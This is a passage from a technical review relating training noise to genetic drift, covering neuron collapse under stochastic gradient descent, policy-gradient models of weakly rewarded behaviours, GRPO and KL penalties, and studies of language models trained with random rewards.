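and does not attract them if the sum is negative. The curvature L″(0) can be negative, which means that the loss falls as the component grows. The set can still attract the weights if the noise increases fast enough with distance from it.

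Chen and colleagues tested this with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With μ = 1.5, the positive minimum is at 1.22. When the noise strength ζ² is 1, the noise has already moved the most likely positive value of θ down to 0.71. Once ζ² reaches 3, the long-run distribution collapses onto zero, the local maximum. In simulations of 10,000 paths at each of 50 noise levels, the share of paths that ended at zero rose suddenly at the predicted threshold.

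With many weights, Chen and colleagues have a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. For every direction n perpendicular to the invariant set, the second derivative along n of

L − ½ tr(D⊥) + (1 − δ)nᵀDn

must be positive for some small positive δ, and the noise along n must itself grow faster than a minimum rate. Here D is a matrix, D⊥ is its part perpendicular to the set, and tr(D⊥) is the total noise in those directions. Noise along n helps collapse, as in one dimension. Noise in the other perpendicular directions works against it, because a sideways kick always increases the distance from the set. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, note that noise of equal strength in two or more perpendicular directions cannot trap the weights by itself. The slope of the loss or weight decay must then supply the rest of the pull. This limits how far the one-dimensional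 example applies to a neuron with thousands of weights.

The equation also leaves out the effects of finite steps. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give an exact condition for discrete steps in one direction. If h is the curvature on a random minibatch, the weights converge to the point in question exactly when the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. For small learning rates this is approximately

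η > −2E[h]/E[h²],

where E denotes an average over minibatches. Suppose h is −1.1 on half of the minibatches and 0.9 on the rest. The average curvature is −0.1, so gradient flow would leave the point. Stochastic gradient descent leaves it at learning rates below about 0.20 and converges to it between 0.20 and 1.53. At higher learning rates it leaves again, but only because training has become unstable.

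### What the noise removes

Collapse depends on how strong a pattern is compared with the noise. Chen and colleagues analysed a single neuron trained with label noise of variance σ². If φ has slope 1 at zero and the noise is as strong as with batches of one example, the neuron collapses when

|Σxy|/Σx² < ησ²/2,

where the left side is the slope of the best straight line through the origin. With a learning rate of 0.1 and label errors of variance 1, noise erases any relationship with a slope below 0.05. If the inputs also have variance 1, such a relationship explains at most 0.25% of the variation in the labels.

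The same threshold appears in the linear networks that Corlouer and colleagues studied, where label noise makes a component of strength s collapse if s is less than ησ²/2. Chen and colleagues trained such a network on data in which eight components were real and the rest came from random errors. Stronger noise during training improved predictions on new data because it suppressed mainly the components that came from the errors. An equally weak real component would disappear too, because the threshold is the same for all components.

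### Evidence from trained image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, trained on small photographs for between 100,000 and a million steps. In several layers they found large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights and, as the invariant set for identical neurons requires, nearly identical outgoing weights. The distances between neurons in these layers started near the value expected for unrelated weights, and many fell towards zero during training.

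To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues removed neurons whose weights were less than 10% as large as the largest in the layer. They then counted neurons as identical if they differed by less than 10% of their size. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, and so did randomly mislabelling some images in each batch. Changing the batch size had an irregular effect, although the theory predicts that smaller batches act like higher learning rates. Chen and colleagues suggest that sampling without replacement and random alterations to the images may explain this.

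The evidence that noise caused the merging is incomplete. Every classifier was trained with weight decay, which can shrink neurons without any noise, and a higher learning rate strengthens that shrinkage at each step. The test with wrong labels avoids this problem, but wrong labels also weaken the systematic push by making the training targets less consistent. Chen and colleagues also replaced the common activation function ReLU with the smoother GELU, because ReLU may have further invariant sets.

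### Why long early training at a high learning rate can help

Training longer at a high learning rate often improves the final network, even after loss and accuracy have stopped improving. Chen and colleagues attribute this to collapse, in which weak components keep shrinking while the learning rate is high. Lowering the rate reduces the noise, so some of these components start to grow again, but those that shrank furthest take longest to return.

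In the earlier illustration, the logarithm of the median component falls by 5 over 1,000 units of time. If the learning rate then drops to a tenth of its value, ζ² falls to 0.003 and the logarithm rises by 0.0085 per unit. Recovery takes about 590 units, but each unit now contains ten times as many steps, so it takes almost six times as many steps as the decline. Training may end before the component recovers.

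The two image classifiers showed the predicted pattern. Their accuracy levelled off within 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Chen and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. The later they lowered it, the fewer independent neurons the networks had at that point and the higher their final accuracy. This supports the explanation, but they did not test whether the benefit would disappear if neurons were kept from merging.

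### Later work and transformers

Later studies confirm that these regions exist under other training methods but disagree about how hard it is for a network to leave them. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam and weight decay have more near-identical neurons when label noise is stronger. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) deliberately uses collapse to produce networks with few active weights. It replaces each weight with a product of several factors and proves that once all the factors are zero, they stay zero.

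In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) link identical neurons to loss of plasticity, in which a trained network learns new tasks more slowly than a fresh one. They built networks with exact copies of neurons and found that neither stochastic gradient descent nor Adam separated the copies. In simple networks, a single step with independent noise of 1% of the gradient's size was enough for the copies to start separating. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also separated them. In vision transformers, which process images with the architecture behind most language models, the copies separated after a small disturbance but did not move far apart.

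Ramachandran and Sra measured the pull towards merging on pairs of neurons in a small transformer. They trained it on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, using AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. Their condition for trapping held at 50–62% of checkpoints, and at 62–66% of those where the pair was already close together. This is evidence that neurons are often pulled towards merging in one small model, but it does not separate the effect of noise from that of weight decay, which they also identify as a cause of merging.

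A favoured change can also fail because the examples that would produce it are too rare. In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted input is negative. The first task, with weight decay, made the neurons almost identical, and the second rewarded separating them. Under gradient flow, they separate in about 8.5% of the time spent on the first task. However, only inputs that activate one neuron and not the other push them apart. When the angle δ between the neurons is small, these inputs make up a fraction δ/π of the total, and training on all other inputs brings the neurons closer together.

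If the angle δ between the neurons is one millionth of a radian, the batch size B is 16, the learning rate η is 0.001 and the weight decay is 0.05, the expected number of inputs in all future training that could separate them is only about 0.1. Once weight decay has brought the neurons together, they therefore usually stay together. Zhao and colleagues found that recovery depends approximately on δB/η, the angle divided by the noise temperature.

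### How collapse compares with fixation

Collapse and the loss of a gene variant both end at a boundary where the noise vanishes, and both can happen despite a systematic advantage. In both cases the average can be misleading. *Structural Drift* points out that a neutral variant's expected frequency never changes. If it starts at 10%, the expected frequency stays at 10%, but in every actual population the variant ends at 0% or 100%.

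The closest biological counterpart, as for minibatch noise in general, is fluctuating selection, here in a very large population. *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift* shows that without drift, the geometric mean of a variant's fitness determines whether it spreads. A variant whose relative fitness alternates between 1.5 and 0.6 has an average fitness of 1.05, but the ratio of its frequency to the other variant's falls by 10% every two generations. In collapse, the average change in log θ plays the same role as the geometric mean. Kimura used the term "quasi-fixation" for the outcome of such a process, in which a frequency keeps approaching 0 or 1 without reaching it.

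Unlike genetic drift, geometric Brownian motion never reaches zero. Ramachandran and Sra likewise note that weights in ordinary networks rarely become exactly zero. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so two neurons can become exactly equal. For weights near 1 in the common 32-bit format, this happens once the weights differ by less than about one part in ten million. At the rate of decline in the earlier illustration, a difference of 1 would shrink to that size in about 3,200 units of time. Rounding can also separate identical neurons again if the processor adds their gradients in different orders.

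A collapsed component can recover more easily than a variant lost through fixation, which returns only through a new mutation or migration. A nearly collapsed component can grow again if the developer lowers the noise temperature or changes the task. Ramachandran and Sra saw merged units separate after a change of task in a toy model. But some losses are harder to reverse. Corlouer and colleagues cite work by Wang and Jacot on linear networks, in which minibatch noise could reduce the number of learned components but not increase it, while added noise of constant strength could do both.

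Chance also affects the final outcome differently in populations and in the one-dimensional model of collapse. A new variant with a 1% advantage takes over a population in about 2% of cases, so populations that start the same can end differently. In the model, a component eventually vanishes in every run if it is below the threshold and eventually grows in every run if it is above. Chance affects how long this takes and which of several interchangeable neurons disappears. Runs can still differ at the end of a limited training period, as the 18% in the illustration shows.

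### From a neuron to a disposition

A disposition, such as a tendency to admit uncertainty, may depend on many neurons in several layers, and each of those neurons may also serve other purposes. Losing one of them may change nothing if others perform the same function. When two neurons become identical, the network may behave exactly as it did just before, but it can no longer use them for different purposes.

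To show that noise erased a disposition, researchers would first have to find the part of the network that produces it and check that removing this part removes the behaviour. They would also need to show that the part has an invariant set, so that its gradients shrink in proportion as it weakens. They could then measure the average push μ and the noise ζ along the direction in which the part grows, and compare μ with ζ²/2. If noise is the cause, the disposition should disappear in most runs with small batches and survive with large ones, at the same learning rate, weight decay and number of steps. None of the experiments on collapse described here measured a disposition this way.

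## Weak rewards against sampling noise in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the probability of a behaviour is analogous to a gene's frequency, and the rewards determine whether selection favours it. Suppose a language model can answer a question with or without a caveat, and answers with a caveat earn slightly more reward on average. A simple mathematical model with one parameter shows how large that advantage must be before training reliably makes caveats common.

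### The mean and variance of one step

Let p be the probability of the behaviour and θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. Even odds correspond to θ = 0, and θ = 4 means that p is about 98%. At each step the model samples G responses. Those with the behaviour earn s more reward on average than those without it. Rewards also vary with standard deviation σ for unrelated reasons, such as whether the answer was correct. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, then changes θ by

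Δθ = (η/G) Σ (rᵢ − b)(xᵢ − p),

where η is the learning rate, rᵢ is the reward of response i, and xᵢ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The baseline b is usually the average reward.

A response shows the behaviour with probability p and then contributes 1 − p times its reward above the baseline. Otherwise it contributes −p times that amount. The baseline cancels on average, which leaves

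mean step = ηs p(1 − p).

If s is small, rᵢ − b has a variance of about σ², and (xᵢ − p)² has an average of p(1 − p). Averaging G independent responses divides the variance by G, so

variance of the step = η²σ² p(1 − p)/G.

### The chance that the better behaviour wins

Suppose training starts at even odds and continues until the log-odds reach either +a or −a. Let u(θ) be the chance of reaching +a first from θ. For small steps, u satisfies the equation that Kimura used for gene frequencies, with the mean and variance of the step in θ as its coefficients. The factor p(1 − p) cancels again, leaving u″ = −2κu′ with

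κ = sG/(ησ²).

Since u is 0 at −a and 1 at +a, the solution is

u(θ) = (1 − e^(−2κ(θ + a))) / (1 − e^(−4κa)).

From even odds, this simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−2κa)).

This has the same form as Kimura's formula, with 2κa in place of Ns and the position between the two limits in place of the starting frequency. But the limits here are arbitrary, and a policy can come back after crossing one, unlike a lost gene variant. A lower learning rate improves the odds because it reduces the mean step in proportion to η and the variance in proportion to η².

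### An illustrative calculation

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Let η = 1, G = 16 and σ = 0.5, which is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward that half of all responses earn. The group size is realistic, since Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with 16 responses per question for up to 1,000 steps in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*.

If s = 0.001, selection moves the log-odds by about 0.25 in 1,000 steps near even odds, while chance typically moves them by about 2. One run could end with the behaviour at 15% and another at 90%. As in the Wright–Fisher model, the effect of selection grows faster than the effect of chance, and exceeds it after σ²/(s²G p(1 − p)) steps.

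| Reward advantage s | Steps until selection overtakes chance | Runs that reach log-odds +4 before −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 62,500 | 63% |
| 0.005 | 2,500 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 625 | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 25 | practically all |

The middle column assumes that the policy stays near even odds. With s = 0.001 it usually doesn't, because runs reach one of the two limits after about 8,600 steps on average, long before selection could overtake chance. Cutting the learning rate to 0.1 makes the effects of selection and chance both ten times smaller, so the overtaking time stays the same. But the policy stays near even odds for longer. Runs then take about 400,000 steps on average to reach a limit, and 99.4% of them reach +4 first.

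### The effective population size of a policy update

Under ordinary gradient steps, the noise in p shrinks much faster than genetic drift as p approaches 0 or 1. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of the change in p is η²σ²[p(1 − p)]³/G, compared with p(1 − p)/N for genetic drift. As p falls from 50% to 1%, the first variance shrinks about 16,000-fold and the second about 25-fold, so no single population size N makes the two equal at both ends of that range.

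Natural-gradient steps remove the mismatch. They divide the change in θ by p(1 − p), which gives a mean change in p of ηs p(1 − p), as in the replicator equation, and a variance of η²σ²p(1 − p)/G. These are the Wright–Fisher values for a selection coefficient of ηs and an effective population size of

Nₑ = G/(η²σ²).

In the illustration with a selection coefficient of s = 0.001, the effective population size is 64. The product of these two numbers, κ, is 0.064, so the behaviour is nearly neutral. On that basis alone, it would have a 52% chance of fixation from even odds.

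Rad and colleagues also describe the noise from sampling a finite number of responses as genetic drift, and their equation gives this noise the Wright–Fisher form. In the one-parameter model, that form is correct for natural-gradient steps but not for ordinary gradient steps.

In the same study, Rad and colleagues conclude that an error-prone reward affects the "rate, not fate" of learning. They measure reward quality by J, the share of correct answers that the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. They trained a model with 3 billion weights to write Python code, with eight responses per problem and five runs per setting. Training with a perfect checker raised accuracy by 8.0 percentage points. The gain was 5.8 points at J = 0.7 and either 3.2 or 1.8 points at J = 0.3, depending on the kind of error.

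However, the conclusion about fate comes from equations that leave out sampling noise. With a finite number of responses, a weaker reward difference also lowers κ, which makes the better behaviour less likely to win. The experiments did not test very weak rewards. Even at J = 0.3, the average reward difference between right and wrong answers is 0.3, which is 300 times the smallest advantage in the table.

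### "Selection" and "mutation" in a policy gradient

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, derived the natural-gradient case with one response per step. They found two terms in the mean change of p, which they named after their counterparts in Kimura's equation for a population:

- selection, ηs p(1 − p)
- mutation, ½η²m(1 − 2p), where m is close to σ² if the baseline is close to the average reward

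The mutation term pushes a behaviour's probability away from both 0 and 1, because equal changes in log-odds produce unequal changes in probability. If the probability is 1%, raising the log-odds by 1 brings it to 2.7% and lowering them by 1 brings it to 0.4%, for an average of 1.5%. Symmetrical noise therefore raises the average probability of a rare behaviour, even though half the changes reduce it. Unlike biological mutation, the mutation term can't introduce a behaviour that the policy never had.

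With 16 responses per step, the mutation term in the illustration is 0.0078(1 − 2p), while the selection term with s = 0.001 never exceeds 0.00025. When the policy is nearly certain of either behaviour, the noise pushes it away from certainty much harder than the reward pushes it towards the better behaviour, so the 52% from Kimura's formula is not a literal forecast. Fabbricatore and Palyulin likewise conclude that high learning rates keep a policy away from certainty, while low rates let it settle on the best action.

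Ordinary gradients have a weaker version of the mutation term. When the better behaviour is almost certain, this term is 1/(2κ) times as large as the selection term, so the behaviour's average probability falls if κ is below ½. The same threshold appears in Lattimore (2026), *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, which studies tasks where each action simply earns a reward. With two actions and κ above ½, expected regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best action) grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the illustration, κ reaches ½ when the reward advantage is about 0.008.

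### When near-certain policies are traps

When a policy almost always chooses the worse action, whether it can recover depends on how fast the better action's probability shrinks during a streak of bad choices.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested a natural-gradient method on a choice between two actions, one always earning a reward of 1 and the other 0. They set the baseline at −1, so both rewards exceeded it and choosing either action made that action more likely to be chosen again. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%. The rewards had no noise, so only the sampling of actions could have caused these failures.

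During a streak of bad choices, this method shrinks the probability of the better action exponentially. The expected number of later attempts at the better action is then finite, and there is a real chance that the method never tries it again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) gives the same explanation for why natural gradients fail without a baseline.

Ordinary gradients shrink the better action's probability more slowly. When one action is nearly certain, choosing it again changes the log-odds only in proportion to the other action's small probability. After t such choices in a row, that probability is roughly proportional to 1/t. Added up over the streak, these probabilities grow without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does, so the policy will eventually try the better action again. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) uses the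 "committal rate", a measure of how quickly a method commits to the actions it samples, to explain why natural gradients can fail where ordinary ones succeed.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that learning with ordinary gradients converges to the best action at any constant learning rate. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves the same for a continuous-time version with noisy rewards.

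These guarantees don't usefully limit how long recovery takes. If training in the illustration never ended, 28% of runs with s = 0.001 would at some point fall to log-odds of −10, where the better behaviour has a probability of 0.005%. From there, noise takes about 1.4 million steps to move the log-odds by 1, and selection takes about 22 million. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) also warns that a bad starting policy can lead to long plateaus. In practice, a run of a few thousand steps would not recover from such a policy.

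Reducing the noise does not always stop a policy from settling on a worse action. Chung and colleagues also studied three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline that minimised the variance of the natural gradient could fall below 0.7, so choosing the second-best action made it more likely to be chosen again, and the policy sometimes settled on it. In theory, a higher baseline always led to the best action, despite its greater variance, because it made the policy less likely to repeat a mediocre action and more likely to try others. Sampling every action often enough, whatever the current policy prefers, also prevents the policy from getting stuck on a worse one.

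### Random winners among several actions

With more than two actions, even the mean step can favour the wrong one. Lattimore considers two good actions with nearly equal rewards among many bad ones. As the bad actions become less probable, both good ones gain probability, but the more probable one gains faster because the policy samples it more often.

For example, suppose the two good actions earn 1 and 0.99, and the rest earn 0. If both good actions have a probability of 12.5%, the mean step raises the log-odds of the best relative to the second-best by 0.00125η. If chance has moved the best to 10% and the second-best to 15%, the mean step lowers those log-odds by 0.036η. The push towards the second-best action is then about 30 times as strong as the original push towards the best. By the time the bad actions have become rare, the policy may almost always choose the same good one, so that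 training, in Lattimore's words, "picks a winner" at random.

To avoid this, the learning rate may have to be as small as the square of the reward gap, ignoring constant factors. With two actions, it only has to be smaller than the gap. For a gap of 0.01, these limits are roughly 0.0001 and 0.01. Jia and Ouyang prove logarithmic regret at higher learning rates, but their bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of actions, so with many actions it doesn't rule out a very long period of poor choices.

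*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the guarantee for small learning rates to individual training steps. The risk is greatest early, before the best action has built up a lead, so the learning rate could in principle rise later, but nobody can observe the lead without already knowing which action is best.

### Loss of diversity among equally good behaviours

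Training can eliminate all but one of several behaviours that earn the same reward, even though selection favours none of them. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyse a bandit with several equally good actions and one bad one. They prove that, with a small enough learning rate and endless training, both REINFORCE and GRPO converge to a policy that takes only one of the good actions.

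Chance gives one action a lead, and the average update then enlarges that lead while the bad action is still present. In REINFORCE without a baseline, sampling noise keeps changing the policy even after the bad action has gone, because every success reinforces whichever action produced it. GRPO makes no update when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, so the loss of diversity slows as failures become rare.

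Language models show a similar narrowing. Dang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on school mathematics, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Its success rate on a single attempt kept rising, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right could fall. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same pattern and attributes it to models converging on a few solutions and leaving out valid alternatives.

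A fall in this measure does not prove that the remaining solutions survived by chance, because a solution that was slightly more common in the starting model could displace the others in every run. The survivors should differ between repeated runs from the same starting model only if chance determined which ones survived.

### Behaviours that are never sampled

If each response shows a behaviour with probability p, the chance that none of n responses shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of 1,000 steps with 16 responses per step samples 16,000 responses, so a behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 20% chance of never appearing, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 has an 85% chance. Selection can't act on a behaviour that never appears, so rewards can't promote it if it is useful and penalties can't remove it if it is harmful.

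A behaviour that goes unsampled keeps a small probability, unlike a word lost from Riis's text model, so it can still appear later in training or when the trained model is used. Rad and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning of this kind can't create a response whose initial probability is exactly zero. It also can't reinforce a response with a tiny probability if the run ends before that response is first sampled.

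A rare behaviour spreads slowly even after it appears. In the one-parameter model with η = 1, a behaviour that starts at a probability of one in 100,000 needs about 100,000 steps to become common, even with a reward advantage of 1. Natural-gradient steps would be much faster, but also much more erratic. If p is 1% and G is 16, a single sampled response that shows the behaviour raises p to about 19% if its reward is 0.5 above the baseline, and cuts p to 0.04% if its reward is 0.5 below.

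### What shared parameters change

In a language model, the same weights affect the log-odds of many behaviours on many questions. For ordinary gradient steps, the η of the one-parameter model is therefore the learning rate set by the developer times the squared length of the gradient of θ with respect to the weights. Applying the formula to a real model would require measuring this length, and η = 1 is an invented value.

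Selection can be much stronger when a behaviour is shared across questions. Suppose a tendency to add caveats has the same log-odds on every question, and each batch contains 512 questions with 16 responses each. Then G is effectively 8,192, and selection overtakes chance after about 122 steps even when s is 0.001. If the tendency depends on separate features of each question, responses to other questions help much less. Real dispositions probably lie between these extremes, so whether a reward is weak depends partly on how widely the behaviour generalises.

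Sharing also creates pushes unrelated to the reward for the behaviour. An update that improves arithmetic may make caveats more or less common. If such side effects are consistently in the same direction, the behaviour hitchhikes on better arithmetic, and the resulting push can be much larger than ηs p(1 − p). If they vary from batch to batch, they add noise. The bandit models leave out these effects because they treat each question as a separate task.

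### What group-normalised advantages change

GRPO replaces rᵢ − b with an advantage, calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail rewards, a correct response gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses in the group. One success among 16 responses gets 3.87, while each success in an evenly divided group gets 1, so a single lucky guess can have a large effect.

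The division changes κ from sG/(ησ²) to sG/(ησ), which is the same as dividing the learning rate by σ. In the illustration, this doubles the learning rate, and a behaviour with s = 0.001 reaches +4 first in 56% of runs instead of 63%.

A bonus that looks negligible next to the main reward can become a strong selective force on questions that the model always answers correctly, because nothing else in the group varies. Suppose all 16 responses are correct, and the eight with a caveat earn 1.001 instead of 1. The standard deviation is then 0.0005, so the responses with a caveat get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant in the denominator. The reward difference of 0.001 therefore has as much effect as the difference between right and wrong answers in an evenly divided group.

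### What penalties for departing from the starting model change

Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If θ₀ is the starting log-odds, the mean step becomes

η p(1 − p)[s − β(θ − θ₀)].

Selection now stops at θ₀ + s/β instead of continuing towards certainty. With s = 0.001 and β = 0.001, the value of β that Wang and colleagues used, a behaviour that starts at 50% would settle at 73% if there were no noise. But near even odds, the pull towards θ₀ takes about 4,000 steps to take effect, so it does little to limit random drift in a run of 1,000 steps.

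A penalty of 0.1 acts within about 40 steps and keeps the log-odds within about 0.3 of their starting value. It also limits the shift due to selection to 0.01, so the behaviour stays close to its original frequency whether or not the reward favours it. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with such a penalty converges, equally good actions end up in the same relative proportions as in the starting model. The penalty therefore preserves variety but can't restore variety that earlier training removed.

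## Experiments with random rewards

Population geneticists isolate drift by studying variants that don't affect fitness. The nearest equivalent for a language model is training with random rewards, where a coin toss decides whether each response earns 1 or 0. The reward carries no information about quality, so selection has nothing to act on. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) proves that replacing the correct answers with any others would not change the probability of any possible training run, because training never uses the answers.

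Some models trained with random rewards became much better at mathematics, although repeated runs might be expected to scatter around the starting model's score. Researchers disagree about why these models improved.

### GRPO with a coin-toss reward

If four responses to a question earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. With random rewards, the opposite rewards (0, 1, 0 and 1) are equally likely and would reverse the sign of every advantage. The average gradient is therefore zero, whatever the responses are. The gradient from an individual response can still be large, especially when only one response in a group earns a reward.

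A zero average push on the weights does not guarantee a zero average change in behaviour. In the log-odds model, symmetrical noise raised the average probability of a rare behaviour. Mao and colleagues give the general form. For a smooth measure of behaviour f, the average change per step is approximately

(η²/2) tr(∇²f C),

where η is the learning rate, ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights, and C is the covariance of the random gradient. The result can be positive or negative, so random rewards can make a model systematically better or worse.

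Clipping is another possible source of systematic change. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and clipping is meant to keep those updates from going too far. For each token (a word or part of a word), GRPO divides the token's current probability by its probability when the response was sampled. With the usual limit of 0.2, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once this ratio passes 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the ratio is still 1.

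These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%. For a token with a probability of 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible to reach, so clipping can limit its decreases but never its increases. Even with random rewards, this could favour what the model already tends to write. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes developers who had a similar problem in ordinary training, where the upper limit restricted how much unlikely tokens could increase in probability and the responses in some groups became nearly identical.

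### Large gains in one model family

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights specialised for mathematics. It initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After 300 steps, the score had risen by 29.1 percentage points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 with rewards only for answers that matched a known wrong answer, and 21.4 with random rewards.

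Random rewards produced similar gains, at different speeds, when the probability of a reward was 0.1%, 30% or 70% instead of 50%. A probability of zero produced no change because all responses then earned the same reward.

Most other models did not benefit. OLMo-2 models stayed roughly level under uninformative rewards, and Llama models stayed level or got worse. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model improved with random rewards, but only after about 100 steps.

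Shao and colleagues looked for a behaviour that might explain the difference. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that included code to over 90%.

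The increased use of code can account for only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points. Even using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, about half of the observed gain. The rest must come from higher accuracy within the two kinds of answer, for example because the model made fewer mistakes or presented its answers in a form that the checker could read.

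### Clipping, leaked answers and measurement

In a 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which amplifies behaviours that were already likely, such as reasoning in code. If so, random rewards help only when a model's most likely behaviours are good ones, which would explain why the same training fails on other models.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found evidence of a bias in the algorithm. In a simple choice task with no language model, GRPO favoured the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. When they trained language models with random rewards, GRPO and PPO, the older method from which GRPO takes clipping, could raise or lower performance considerably. Performance stayed roughly the same with two other methods.

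They also argue that flaws in evaluation explain some of the reported gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticise several reinforcement learning studies, including that of Shao and colleagues. They compare the reported scores after training with published scores for the untrained models, and argue that the starting scores in the studies were too low. If a better prompt could produce the same improvement without training, the gain would be weak evidence that training had improved reasoning. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes give it a high score before training.

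A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5's training data included benchmark problems, so it tested the model on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, but random rewards did not. Results from Shao and colleagues also fit this explanation. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, random rewards added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

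*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internals and concluded that random rewards activate a shortcut for recalling memorised answers. However, it treated a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. Questions that the model had learned to solve would also meet this criterion.

### Entropy falls, but scores need not rise

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the clipping explanation by switching clipping off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, using 16 responses per question and otherwise nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as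 the correction from clipping.

They also varied the clipping limit, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones all reached about 70% on MATH-500, regardless of how strict the limit was.

Clipping did consistently affect entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible responses. Entropy fell in the runs with clipping and rose in those without it. Chen and colleagues explain the rise using the example of a policy that chooses between two responses. Without clipping, random updates lower its expected entropy if the more likely response has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it if the probability is higher. When the odds are near even, any change makes the policy more one-sided, but a policy that is already one-sided has more room to move back toward even odds. By the corresponding measure for more than two responses,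 Qwen2.5-Math-7B was one-sided enough for entropy to rise on 358 of 500 questions.

Scores did not follow entropy. They could improve while entropy rose, and when the training questions were harder, clipping lowered entropy without improving scores much. Chen and colleagues say the scores on the harder questions resembled a random walk.

They also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Without clipping, a version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150 when its gradients became extremely large. It also improved with clipping. The reasoning model QwQ-32B improved on hard contest problems, while the small Qwen2.5-Math model did not show similar gains on MATH-500, despite possible leaks in its training data. These results are evidence that leaked answers do not fully explain the gains, but the study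 is inconsistent about Llama. It describes the family as having no reported contamination, yet elsewhere refers to contamination in the models from which the improved version was made.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit from random rewards because most of their responses are correct, which leaves fewer wrong ones to reward by accident. They measure the harm as how much less advantage correct responses receive under random rewards than under accurate ones. If c of G responses are correct, the expected loss is c(G − c)/G, which is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

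Correct responses get no net advantage on average, however strong the model is, because the loss always equals the total advantage that accurate rewards would give. Both get smaller as a strong model improves. The calculation can help explain why scores fluctuate less in strong models, but not why they rise.

### Two checkpoints, identical responses and identical luck

Mao and colleagues gave two models the same accidental rewards for the same responses. The models were two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining. The later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text.

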